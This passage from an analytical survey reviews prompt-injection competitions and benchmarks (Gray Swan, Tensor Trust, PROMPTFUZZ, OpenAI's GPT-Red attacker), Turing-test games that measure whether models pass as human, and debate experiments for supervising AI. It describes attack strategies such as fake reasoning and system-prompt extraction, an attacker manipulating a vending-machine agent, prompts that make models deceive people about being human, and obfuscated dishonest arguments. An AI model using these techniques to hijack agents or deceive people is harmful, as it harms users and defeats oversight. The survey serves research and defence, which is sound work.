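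The filter for defences has the opposite effect on the last column. The reference models accept most correct codes partly because the researchers removed defences where two or more of these models refused the correct code.

### How Gray Swan chose its attacks

Gray Swan's two benchmarks contain individual attacks that succeeded in its competitions. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes selecting attacks for the first benchmark by applying a stricter judge and then taking up to five for each combination of scenario and model. With 44 scenarios and 22 models, the maximum was 4,840 attacks. The paper reports a final set of 4,700, so players had supplied enough good attacks for nearly every combination.

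For the second benchmark, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each combination. Many combinations had fewer than nine and some had none, which left 2,679 attacks in total. Only 44 of them had worked against Claude Opus 4.5, while an equal split among the 13 models would have given each about 206. The limit keeps the weakest models from supplying thousands of attacks, but it doesn't add attacks on the strongest ones. An average over this set therefore mostly describes attacks that worked on weaker models.

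Neither limit applies to individual players. The participant who won with 63 near-copies in 21 scenarios could fill many places in the second set, since each scenario and model has its own allowance. Also limiting the number of attacks from one player, or from one family of similar texts, would make the set more varied.

Gray Swan also published 95 of the attacks, filtered in the opposite direction: they had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL but had not transferred to any of the closed models. Publishing them is therefore less risky, but a closed model from the competition should score almost perfectly on them whether or not it is robust. Dziemian and colleagues offer to run the full benchmark for researchers who ask.

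### Whether people wrote the attacks

Researchers value these logs partly because people wrote the attacks, but some of the text came from machines. HackAPrompt's winning team, for example, used a program to shorten a prompt. Toyer and colleagues quote wording from Tensor Trust as an example of a common strategy, and a player told them that GPT-4 had written it. Tensor Trust's developers asked players in the game's terms not to use bots, but a player could still paste in a chatbot's draft, which the log would record as that player's attack.

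*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) tested how well machine-written attacks could do in the game. Its program is based on fuzzing, which tests software with many altered inputs. For each of the two Tensor Trust benchmarks, the program started with 80 of the players' attacks and had GPT-3.5 Turbo lengthen, shorten, combine and rephrase them. It tried the new attacks on a sample of defences and kept altering the attacks that worked. A search of up to 150,000 queries cost about $30.

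In May 2024 the researchers entered the ten best prompts into the live game by hand. Within two hours their account was seventh out of more than 4,000, and they had broken into the accounts ranked fifth, sixth, eighth and tenth. They then stopped to avoid being unfair to other players. The benchmarks can't contain these ten prompts, because the first release came out six months earlier.

Seventh place overstates how well the prompts worked against an average defence, because the leaderboard ranked accounts by money and a few raids on rich players could earn a lot. In the live game, 14.1% of the account's attacks succeeded. The program's best single prompt had beaten 64.9% of the benchmark defences for extraction and 75.3% for hijacking. The rates measure success differently, but one likely reason for the gap is that the program had searched for prompts using the benchmark defences and had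 not seen the ones in the live game.

The program also needed players' texts to start from. Its best prompts differed greatly from the texts they descended from, some of which had been poor attacks, so it is hard to say whether those prompts are human or machine work.

Whether a person or a model wrote an attack makes little difference when researchers use it to test a model, but it matters more when they use a log to learn what attacks people can invent or to train a filter that recognises human attackers. Organisers could at least ask players, when they submit an attack, whether a model helped them write it.

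### Transfer from one model to another

An attack found in a contest is more useful to other developers if it transfers to their models. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by running the 2,679 attacks on all 13 models from the second competition and on two others. Four models that can't process images faced only 2,449 of them. How well an attack transferred depended heavily on which model it had originally beaten:

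| Attacks that had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5; over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% on Opus 4.5; 1% on Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Gray Swan's first competition had a similar pattern. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, transferred best to other models, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.

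Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack that gets past strong safety training also works on other models because it must exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while attacks on weak models can rely on simpler tricks. This is plausible, but differences between the scenarios could also explain the results in the matrix. Players broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 main scenarios, and those were probably easy ones for attackers. Attacks on Qwen3 VL came from a wider range of scenarios, including some in which nobody had beaten Opus. The researchers could remove this difference by comparing attacks only within the scenarios where both models had failed.

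Players may also have raised the transfer rates by reusing attacks. A player who found an attack that worked on one model could try it on the others. If it eventually beat Opus, it entered the benchmark as an attack on Opus, even though it had already worked on another model. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this reuse may inflate their results.

The rates for Opus attacks are also rough because there were only 44 attacks. If they were independent, a success rate of 44% would have a 95% interval of about 29% to 59%, and near-copies among them would widen it. Even so, the contrast with Qwen is too large to be due to chance alone.

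A company that tests a strong model with attacks collected from a weak one will learn little, because nearly all the attacks will fail. Attacks that have beaten the strongest model are a much harder test for other models, but they are also the most useful to criminals.

The weaker models ranked differently on the benchmark than in the live competition. In the competition, attacks succeeded far more often per attempt against Gemini 2.5 Pro than against any other model. On the benchmark, they succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini, compared with 53% against Qwen3 VL and 51% against Amazon's Nova 1 Premier. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.5%.

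Even that 2.5% includes some attacks that had originally beaten Opus, because the researchers did not exclude a model's own attacks from its score. Of the roughly 67 successes, at least 22 were repeats, since at least half of the 44 attacks that had originally beaten Opus worked again. The success rate for attacks that had originally beaten other models was therefore at most about 1.7%.

### Transfer from a game to a real product

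To find out whether Tensor Trust attacks worked outside the game, Toyer and colleagues tried some on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard. All three chatbots refused a mild request for a joke about the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, so the researchers adapted three players' attacks to ask for one. They tested each attack with ten wordings of the request. For comparison, they also sent the requests alone and after an irrelevant passage from a bicycle review.

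One of the three attacks reliably produced jokes from all three chatbots. The other two did no better than the bicycle review. The researchers chose these three because the attacks had already shown some promise on one prompt, so the share of attacks in the whole log that would transfer is probably well below a third. The ten wordings were close paraphrases, so they provide less evidence than ten different forbidden requests would.

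The researchers also looked for real applications on which to test prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They could usually override an application's system prompt with little effort, so they did not need the players' more elaborate methods. This limits the practical value of a game with strong defences, because criminals can use simpler attacks if real products have weaker ones.

Yu and colleagues tested a task closer to the game, getting an application to reveal its system prompt. They adapted six of their program's extraction prompts and tried them on 20 popular applications, ten from the Coze platform and ten from OpenAI's store. The best prompt worked on 13 of the 20. Unlike the joke experiment, this test did not compare the prompts with a plain request. Toyer and colleagues had easily overridden such applications, so a plain request might have worked on several of these too.

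Both experiments used products from 2023 or 2024, so their success rates don't describe current chatbots. The experiments do suggest that an attack is more likely to transfer when the real task resembles the game's, as revealing a system prompt resembles revealing an access code. Producing a forbidden joke is less similar, because the model has to go against its safety training as well as its current instructions.

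### Later use and ageing

Researchers have used the logs to train models as well as to test them. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, training it further on 1,940 examples, including ones that taught it to resist hijacking and extraction. Afterwards, none of the players' original attacks in the test beat more than 5% of the defences. But when the researchers ran their program again on the new model, it found prompts that each beat more than 10% of the defences. Together, its prompts beat over 40%. Testing with only the players' original attacks could therefore have made the training seem more effective than it was.

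A new model can resist a fixed set of old attacks but still be vulnerable to new ones from an attacker who adapts to it.

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) presents b3, a benchmark built from attacks that players wrote in a version of Gandalf about AI agents. Each test covers a single moment when an attack reaches the model inside an agent, which the researchers call a threat snapshot, so a developer can compare models without running a whole agent. Among 34 models, size was not correlated with security, which agrees with the finding from Gray Swan's competitions that larger models were not reliably safer. The benchmark leaves out external defences, so a company can use it to choose a model but not to judge a finished product.

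Gray Swan's first benchmark lost much of its difficulty within about a year. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reported that, when the benchmark was new, 10 to 100 attacks per scenario were enough to break most models in nearly every scenario. These models included Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition. By 2026, Anthropic reported almost no successes against Claude Mythos Preview even after 100 attempts. The second benchmark may become easier just as quickly. Its attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

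Some of this improvement is probably general, and some may come from learning the particular attacks. Gray Swan gave each participating developer all the successful and failed attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, so that the developer could improve its defences. A developer that trains on this data should do better on a benchmark drawn from the same competition. Keeping the benchmark private prevents the public from studying the attacks, but it doesn't prevent overlap between the benchmark and the developers' training data.

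Dziemian and colleagues plan to hold new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and models. Each will produce a new set of attacks, so a change in scores could come from the attacks as well as the models. Running the old and new sets on the same models would show how much harder the new one is.

### The case for automated attackers

Developers increasingly use models to produce attacks, and the evidence for this approach has become much stronger. OpenAI noted in an earlier account that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or invented new ones that didn't work. In October 2025, *Breaking Agent Backbones* still described automated attacks as insufficient for its tasks, because each attack had to fit the agent's situation. That December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company used an attacker trained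 by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to find flaws in its browser agent.

In July 2026, OpenAI described a stronger attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained together with a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a genuine failure, such as a successful prompt injection. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and completing their original task, so they couldn't succeed by refusing everything. As they improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used as much computing power as in some of its largest training runs of this kind.

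OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of Gray Swan's second competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on, compared with 13% for people. After practising on a simulation, it also attacked a working vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It got the agent to cut a product's price to 50 cents, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order.

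The 84% and 13% are hard to compare as measures of skill. GPT-5.1 joined only for the competition's second main wave and received fewer attempts than the other models. OpenAI's announcement doesn't include the number of attempts that people or GPT-Red made on each scenario. If every attempt had a 1% chance of success, whoever made it, 14 attempts per scenario would break about 13% of the scenarios, and 182 would break about 84%. GPT-Red could therefore have done much better just by making 13 times as many attempts.

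A developer may not care about this distinction. If a program can make far more attempts at an acceptable cost, it will find more failures, even if a person's average attempt is just as good. It can also attack a model before release and produce enough examples for training. OpenAI argues that human testing is too slow and can't supply the volume and variety of attacks training requires.

### The case for keeping players

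Players found at least one important type of attack before GPT-Red did. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering a "novel class" of attack that uses fake reasoning, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, reports that the team had never seen it. But *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* had already listed fake reasoning among the common strategies in Gray Swan's spring 2025 competition. Fake reasoning was also the most successful strategy in the second competition. OpenAI may have meant a narrower version, and its program did make the idea very effective, with success rates reaching 95% or more against GPT-5.1. Still, the company could have learned about this type of attack earlier from a contest log.

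Players can also test models trained against an automated attacker. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol on GPT-Red's attacks, and the model then failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. The test used new environments but the same attacker, so part of the improvement could come from learning the kinds of attacks GPT-Red tends to produce. Players who weren't involved in the training might try attacks that GPT-Red never would. If their attacks also failed, the case for general robustness would be much stronger. A different company's automated attacker could provide a similar check.

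Some questions are about people and can't be answered by running a program. For example, a log of GPT-Red's attacks can't show how players copy one another or how long they persist after a failure. Players from different countries can also object to behaviour that a developer never thought to define as a failure, as participants in Singapore's 2024 exercise did.

For a developer with a clear win condition and a large computing budget, automated attackers now seem better at finding most failures. A contest is still worth running as an occasional outside test and a source of new ideas, but no longer as the main supply of training examples. *Breaking Agent Backbones* warns that collecting attacks from the public may stop working well as models become more powerful, because too few players will be able to beat them.

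OpenAI still uses human and outside testers alongside GPT-Red. It keeps GPT-Red private to prevent criminals from using it, so other researchers can't use it to check OpenAI's results. They need their own attackers, and a public contest is one of the few ways to get them without training a model on GPT-Red's scale.

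## Games of telling people from machines

Even a model that resisted every attack in Gray Swan's competitions could help a criminal deceive people, for example by posing as a friendly stranger online, winning someone's trust and asking for money. In UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the cognitive scientist Benjamin Bergen warns of bots that persuade people to reveal their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. Honest people can suffer too, because anyone who knows that machines can pass as human may start to doubt real strangers.

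Games in which players judge whether a chat partner is a person or a machine measure one part of this danger, the ability to pass as a person in conversation. The usual result is a pass rate:

pass rate = conversations in which the judge calls the partner human / all conversations with that kind of partner

Researchers calculate it for real people as well as for machines, since judges often mistake people for machines.

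These games descend from the "imitation game" that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Turing predicted that in about 50 years an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, not the criterion for the test. Some writers nonetheless treat it as the pass mark, so that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges.

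### Human or Not

AI21 Labs, a company that makes language models, put Human or Not online in 2023. The software paired each player at random with another player or with a bot for a two-minute chat. The two sides took turns, with 20 seconds to write each message and a limit of 100 characters. In most chats, each side sent only four or five messages.

The bots ran on several models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2. Each had a character to play, often with a name, an age, a job and a style of writing, and some had instructions to make spelling mistakes. The software gave the bots local news and weather, and it delayed their replies to imitate typing. Some bots left the chat if the player offended them.

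Over 1.5 million people played in the first month. They correctly guessed whether their partner was a person or a bot 68% of the time. They were right 73% of the time when the partner was a person and 60% when it was a bot, so bots passed as human 40% of the time.

If *b* is the share of guesses that were about bots, these figures also imply that 0.60*b* + 0.73(1 − *b*) = 0.68, so *b* is about 38%. Jannai and colleagues write that players were talking to an AI at least half the time. Both figures can be right, because a chat between two people produces two guesses and a chat with a bot produces one. If 55% of the chats involved a bot, about 38% of the guesses would be about bots.

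The 32% figure in VentureBeat's *One third of people can't tell a human from an AI* is the share of guesses that were wrong, but the article reported it as the share of people who couldn't tell the difference. A player who guesses at random is still right half the time. If players had either known the answer or guessed at random each time, they would have been guessing at random 64% of the time.

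### How players looked for machines

Jannai and colleagues searched the chats for common strategies and calculated how often the players who used them guessed correctly:

| What the player did | Correct about people | Correct about bots | Gap between pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 73% | 60% | 33 points |
| Was very polite | 80.9% | 52.2% | 33 points |
| Discussed social media trends | 79.7% | 55.4% | 35 points |
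| Was rude or vulgar | 76.2% | 63.6% | 40 points |
| Asked for something an AI usually refuses | 74.8% | 64.9% | 40 points |

The last column is the pass rate of people minus the pass rate of bots. It would be zero for players who couldn't tell the two apart. Very polite players recognised people unusually often, but only because they tended to call everyone human. Rude players and those who made forbidden requests identified both people and bots more accurately. Their methods may not be the reason, because players chose their own strategies and the better judges may have preferred these.

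Many players took spelling mistakes as a sign of a person, but some bots made them on purpose, so they were a poor guide. In 26,000 chats that mentioned spelling, players identified the bot only 54.7% of the time. Questions about opinions, relationships or religion made almost no difference. Questions about geopolitical conflicts raised the figure to 68%, though that is based on only 2,500 chats.

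Other players exploited the way language models work. They switched languages, and some bots gave sensible answers while claiming to know only English. They also asked for words spelled backwards, which was hard for models that read text in tokens instead of letters. Players tried to prove that they were human by swearing or mentioning things on the screen that a bot couldn't see, such as the background colour.

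### People pretending to be machines

Many players instead tried to make their partner think they were a bot. They avoided slang, punctuated carefully and refused to share opinions. Variants of "As an AI language model" were among the most common phrases in human-written messages.

Using such phrases did not help people pass as bots. Partners correctly judged 75.3% of these players to be human, slightly more than the 73% for people in general. The players whom others most often mistook for bots reused replies that bots had given them in earlier chats.

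Players who pretend to be bots distort the comparison between people and machines. When they succeed, they lower the share of people judged to be human, which should serve as the baseline. They also help the bots, because when a bot wrote nonsense, players often decided that it was a person pretending to be a bot. Both effects make machines look more like people than they would if everyone played honestly. AI21 didn't record what players were trying to do, so nobody can calculate the size of either effect. The company did hide each partner's guess to avoid encouraging imitation.

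### Public and recruited players

In Bergen and Cameron Jones's studies, an interrogator asks the questions and a "witness", either a person or a model, tries to seem human. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), they used a public website that they advertised on social media. For *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), they recruited participants through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. They ran a third study in 2025. All three also tested ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

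| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,979 unpaid volunteers | 500 recruited participants | 126 students and 158 recruited participants |
| Games each | No limit | One | Eight |
| Format | One witness | One witness | Two witnesses, a person and an AI |
| Time limit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Most successful AI | GPT-4, 49.7% | GPT-4, 54% | GPT-4.5, 73% |
| People | 66% | 67% | 27% against GPT-4.5 |
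| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |

The first two studies come closest to isolating the effect of recruitment, because they share a format, a time limit and nearly the same GPT-4 prompt. The pass rates for people and ELIZA were almost the same with paid participants as with volunteers, and GPT-4's was only about four points higher. Some human witnesses on the website pretended to be an AI for fun. If enough of them had done this to noticeably lower the pass rate for people, that rate should have been clearly higher in the paid study, unless some other change hid the difference.

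GPT-3.5 is an exception. With the prompt that worked best for GPT-4, it passed in 14% of 28 games on the website. With a slightly edited version of that prompt, it passed in 50% of 101 games in the paid study, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The paid study used a later version of the model and gave it more recent news. The 14% may also be too low, because the website's software gave more games to witnesses that were doing well, which left a witness with an unlucky start little opportunity to recover.

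The studies disagree about whether knowledge of language models helps judges. On the website, people who said they knew something about language models were more accurate, and players improved with practice. In the paid study, this knowledge made no difference. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which turned 557 pairs of conversations from the 2025 study into a test for AI judges, reports that the original study found no consistent link between accuracy and age, knowledge of language models or use of chatbots. In these samples, the judges' characteristics seem to have mattered much less than the instructions researchers gave the machine.

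### The machine's instructions

The 2023 website provides the clearest evidence about the effect of prompts, because Jones and Bergen tested many of them on the same pool of visitors. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% with the worst prompt to 49.7% with the best. It was 21% with a prompt that AI21 had published for Human or Not.

The best prompt told GPT-4 to act like a young, slightly rude person who didn't take the game seriously, wrote very short messages and made some spelling mistakes. Small changes affected the pass rate, which was 35% when the prompt asked for fewer mistakes, and 30% with the original prompt but a lower setting for how varied the model's replies are. Each of these versions played fewer than 100 games, so the figures are rough.

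The same was true of the 2025 study, whose models did much better when the prompt gave them a human character to play, as Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues note in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026).

A pass rate therefore describes a model together with its prompt. A low rate doesn't show that a model can't pass as human, since someone else may write a better prompt. For judging the risk of fraud, the highest rate matters more than the average, because a criminal can try many prompts and keep the best. The best of many prompts may have scored well partly by luck, but the 2024 study tested a lightly edited version of that prompt on new people, and GPT-4 did slightly better than before.

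### One witness or two

GPT-4's 54% and GPT-4.5's 73% can't be compared directly because the tests had different formats. GPT-4's judges questioned one witness at a time, so they could call both the model and the person human. GPT-4.5's judges had to choose which of two witnesses was human, so the model's and the person's pass rates add up to 100%, and 50% means that the judges can't tell them apart.

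The 2024 result can be converted roughly. Suppose a judge had met GPT-4 and a person together, formed the 2024 verdicts about each of them independently, and tossed a coin whenever the verdicts matched. GPT-4 would have been the judge's choice this often:

0.54 × 0.33 + ½ × (0.54 × 0.67 + 0.46 × 0.33) ≈ 0.44

GPT-4 was somewhat less convincing than a real person, whereas judges chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. The headline of PsyPost's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* fits this result. But the model, the players and the format all changed between the two studies, so the improvement can't be credited to the model alone.

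*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later test in Finnish, in which a person and ChatGPT 5.2 again answered the same judge. The paper reports in its title that the model passed, but the sample was small. Only 36 of the 66 people who registered finished, and they may have differed from those who dropped out.

### Groups and voices

The Turing Game puts two people and one bot in a chat with no time limit. Each person has to work out which of the other two is the machine, and the people win only if both are right. A player who fools the other person therefore also loses, which removes the main reason to pretend to be a bot. *The Turing Game* (Lewandowski, Schmid and colleagues, 2024) describes the game's public launch at the Ars Electronica Festival in Austria in September 2024. Most of the later data also came from players in Austria.

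People won 76% of the games that ended in a win or a loss, according to a chapter in *ToM4AI 2025*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2025). Two players guessing at random would win 25%. If both players were right in 76% of games, the average player was right in 76% to 88%, depending on how often both were wrong in the same game.

The result looks much less impressive when all games are included. People won 48% of them, bots won 15%, and a player gave up in about a quarter. If players gave up mostly when they were unsure, the 76% overstates their skill.

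In the TuringHotel game of Di Maio and colleagues, four participants talk for three minutes, and then each of them, including any AI agents, says which of the others were people. Nobody knows beforehand how many of the four are people. Seventeen people and 19 AI agents took part. The people's judgments were 72% accurate, and the AI agents' were 47% accurate.

The 72% is less impressive than it seems. Di Maio and colleagues say an answer is correct only if it names every person and no machine, which random guessing would achieve one time in eight. But they also give separate accuracies for each model that the agents ran on, which makes more sense if they scored each participant separately. They report that half of the participants labelled human were human, and that people identified 66% of the real humans. If the 72% is the share of individual labels that were correct, these figures imply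 that only about 28% of the participants judged were human, so calling everybody a machine would also have scored 72%.

The agents were fairly easy to spot for other reasons. They ran on small open models, wrote messages more than three times as long as people's, and made about half as many spelling mistakes. Thirteen of the 17 people worked or studied in computing.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people compared a real group discussion with one written entirely by a model, and picked the real one 61% of the time.

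Voices were much easier to identify than text. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,968 judgements from a game with 397 players, who listened to short recordings of conversations and decided whether the second speaker was human. Nine speech systems passed as human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for real people speaking Chinese. What the systems said usually made sense, but their main weaknesses were flat rhythm, misplaced emphasis and a lack of hesitation.

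Li and colleagues removed recordings in which a system admitted to being an AI, so the systems might do worse in unedited conversations. The players also could only listen, and couldn't interrupt or ask a difficult question as someone on the phone could. Players most familiar with AI were right 79% of the time, and the least familiar 64%. The game had collected these judgements by September 2025, so the pass rates don't cover the newest speech systems.

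### How much time judges need

More time should help a judge, but the time limit is a poor measure of how much the players talked. Games on the 2023 website averaged three minutes and 15 seconds, and nearly a third ended within two minutes. They averaged nine messages, about the same as in Human or Not, although each message could be three times as long.

In the Turing Game, people won more often in longer games, up to about three minutes, after which extra time made little difference. But players decided when to vote, so a game may have been short because the bot was obvious or the player was impatient, or long because the bot was convincing. *The Collective Turing Test* found no significant effect of length, but its participants read finished discussions and couldn't use the extra time to ask questions.

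None of these studies randomly assigned different time limits, and comparing Human or Not with the 2023 website can't replace such an experiment. Bots passed 40% of the time in Human or Not, where games lasted two minutes, and GPT-4 with one of AI21's prompts passed 21% of the time on the website, where games lasted five. The lower rate is what we would expect if more time helps judges, but that prompt appeared in only 43 games, and the website's interrogators didn't have to spend time proving that they were human.

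### How many machines judges expect

A judge who expects mostly machines will call more partners machines, whatever they say. This lowers the pass rate for people as well as for models. On the 2023 website, often only one person was online, so the software kept matching that person with AI witnesses. Players told Jones and Bergen that they had come to expect a machine, so the researchers discarded 2,104 games in which the interrogator had met an AI three times in a row. Of the remaining 4,730 games, 83% still had an AI witness. The share was 75% in the 2024 study, and the 2025 format fixed it at 50%.

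Suspicion lowers the pass rates of both people and machines, so the gap between the two rates partly corrects for it. The gap was 33 points in Human or Not, about 16 on the website and 13 in the 2024 study. By this measure, Human or Not players were the best at telling people from machines, probably because Jones and Bergen used a more convincing prompt in the other two.

The reliability of a judge's verdict also depends on how common machines are. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 strangers online are machines, and that a judge is as accurate as the average Human or Not player. The judge will catch 30 of the 50 machines but will also mistake 27% of the 950 people, or about 257, for machines, so about nine in ten "machine" verdicts will be wrong. The judge's "human" verdicts will be right 97% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 95% the judge would get by calling everyone human.

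### When nobody is looking for a machine

All these players knew they might be talking to a machine, and most had nothing to do but look for one. People in ordinary conversations are thinking about other things, so Jones and Bergen argue that their results are probably a lower bound on how often models could deceive people in everyday settings.

This evidence is convincing for short text chats with strangers. Interrogators who were trying to detect GPT-4 did no better than chance. They weren't simply guessing, since they were 73% confident on average when they called GPT-4 human. Someone who hasn't considered that they might be talking to a machine would be unlikely to do better. The tested models are also old by now, and criminals can use newer ones.

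The argument is weaker for other situations. A fraud may last for weeks, and the victim may ask for a phone call, where the speech systems of 2025 would have been at a disadvantage. A request for money can itself make people suspicious. Pretending to be a victim's sister is harder than pretending to be a stranger, because the victim knows things that the machine doesn't. A player who decides that a partner is human hasn't agreed to send them money, so the pass rate doesn't measure how many frauds would succeed.

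Researchers could better test everyday deception by recruiting people to chat with strangers about another subject, such as films, and asking only afterwards whether any of the strangers had seemed like a machine. They could warn a random half of the participants beforehand to measure how much the warning helps. The experiment would require deceiving the other half, so the organisers would need a form of consent that doesn't reveal the purpose.

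## Debate games

In a debate game, two players see something the judge can't, and they argue for opposite answers to a question. Usually one argues for the truth and the other for a falsehood, and the judge decides whom to believe. In that setup, the judge has help from one player, unlike in most Turing-test games, but isn't told which one. Researchers want to know whether a judge who knows less than both players can find the truth this way.

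Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers, and people can't reliably rate answers they don't understand. If debate works, a person could supervise a model that knows more than they do by having a second copy of the model argue against the first copy's answers.

### The game and its theory

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. A human judge then decides the winner by voting for the system that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each system for whatever persuades the judge.

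Proponents of debate training hope that honest arguments will be the most persuasive. Their central claim is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If they are right, AI systems trained only to win debates would learn to tell the truth.

A debate can be short because it follows a single line of disagreement. Suppose a liar claims that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. The opponent asks how many there are up to 10. If the liar answers five, the count for that half is wrong. If the liar truthfully answers four, the count for the other half must be five, which is also wrong. The opponent picks the false half and repeats the question until the players disagree only about whether one number is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 halvings.

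Irving and colleagues prove that a debate between perfect players would let a judge limited to quick checks settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Without a debate, the same judge could check proposed answers, but could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. The researchers call this an analogy, since people aren't algorithms. The argument also needs an honest player who always knows which half of the opponent's argument is false.

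### Digits, cats and dogs

The first experiment involved no people. Two programs saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw none of it. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, by taking turns to reveal single pixels. Irving and colleagues compared the results with the judge's accuracy on randomly chosen pixels:

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar free to change the claim | Debate, liar's claim fixed at the start |
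|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did better in a debate even though a liar chose half the pixels. Making the liar commit to one digit at the start helped a lot, because it could no longer switch to whichever wrong digit fit the pixels already shown. The experiment supports the logic of the game but provides little evidence about people arguing in words. Pixels, unlike statements, can't be false or ambiguous, and both programs could test thousands of possible continuations on the judge before each move.

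Irving and colleagues built a prototype website where people played two debaters and a judge. Only the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog. They could write to the judge and draw rectangles, and each could reveal one pixel during the debate. The researchers played informally and found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game. An honest player could keep asking what was next to an invented detail until the dispute came down to a single pixel.

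The 2018 paper doesn't say how many games, players or wins the website had, and leaves formal trials to future work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), a follow-up, again reports only that the honest player won most informal games, so neither paper contains data from the site that another researcher could analyse. The follow-up also explains why the team was wary of running a full experiment. A judge could ask each player to name as many details of the picture as possible in 15 seconds, which is easier when describing a real picture than when inventing one. The honest player would win, but an AI system might invent details just as quickly, so the result wouldn't carry over to debates between AI systems.

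### Physics and hidden errors

OpenAI's researchers then tried harder questions with small groups. In early 2020, *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, described debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The researchers wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes.

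The researchers published no accuracy rate, but they report that their early debates didn't work reliably, even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest player ignored awkward questions, changed the subject, or used ambiguous words. For example, "the iceberg's displacement" could include the air bubble in one sentence and leave it out in the next.

The team responded with stricter rules. Each round narrowed the debate to one disputed claim, and a player could cross-examine an earlier version of the opponent that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. For human players, a teammate who had read only the earlier part could answer instead.

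In August 2020, Barnes posted *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, which invited outsiders who were good at physics, argument and deception to look for flaws in these rules by playing the dishonest side. Honest debaters would earn $30 an hour and ideally train for at least five hours a week for two months or more. The team planned to start with a few dishonest players and perhaps offer prizes for dishonest wins later. The exercise resembled a jailbreak contest in which the target was the judging procedure.

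That December, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* a dishonest strategy they couldn't stop, called the obfuscated argument. The dishonest player supports a false answer with two claims, one of which must be false, and chooses them so that neither player can tell which. The dishonest player then supports each claim with two more in the same way. After five rounds there are 32 claims, and in the simplest case only one is false. The honest player knows the conclusion is wrong but has about a 3% chance of picking the false claim. A judge who checks any one claim will almost certainly find it true.

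A long honest argument can look the same to the judge as an obfuscated one, which contains a mistake that is hard to find. In both cases, every claim the judge checks is true, and the opponent insists that there is a mistake somewhere else. Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying.

The work doesn't report how often judges fell for these arguments, but it undermines the theory's assumption that the honest player can always find the false half. An expert may know an answer from experience but be unable to find the error in someone else's long proof.

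### Reading debates

Parrish and colleagues tested debate on reading comprehension in two 2022 studies. Players had one or two turns to argue for different answers to a question about a story, and the judge could look at the story for 90 seconds. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) report in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that the debates didn't significantly improve the judges' accuracy. They suggest possible reasons: the debates were too short for players to defend their claims, the judges couldn't ask questions, and judges may have learned more from skimming the story than from the debaters.

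They changed all three conditions in their own experiment. The judge saw the story, a piece of science fiction about 28,000 characters long, only in short quotations that the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers.

For comparison, some judges took part in "consultancy", where they talked to a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers, bringing the total to 413 sessions.

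| Format | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| One human adviser | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| Debate between two copies of GPT-4 | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 as the one adviser | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

The score in the last column rewards judges for stating their confidence honestly:

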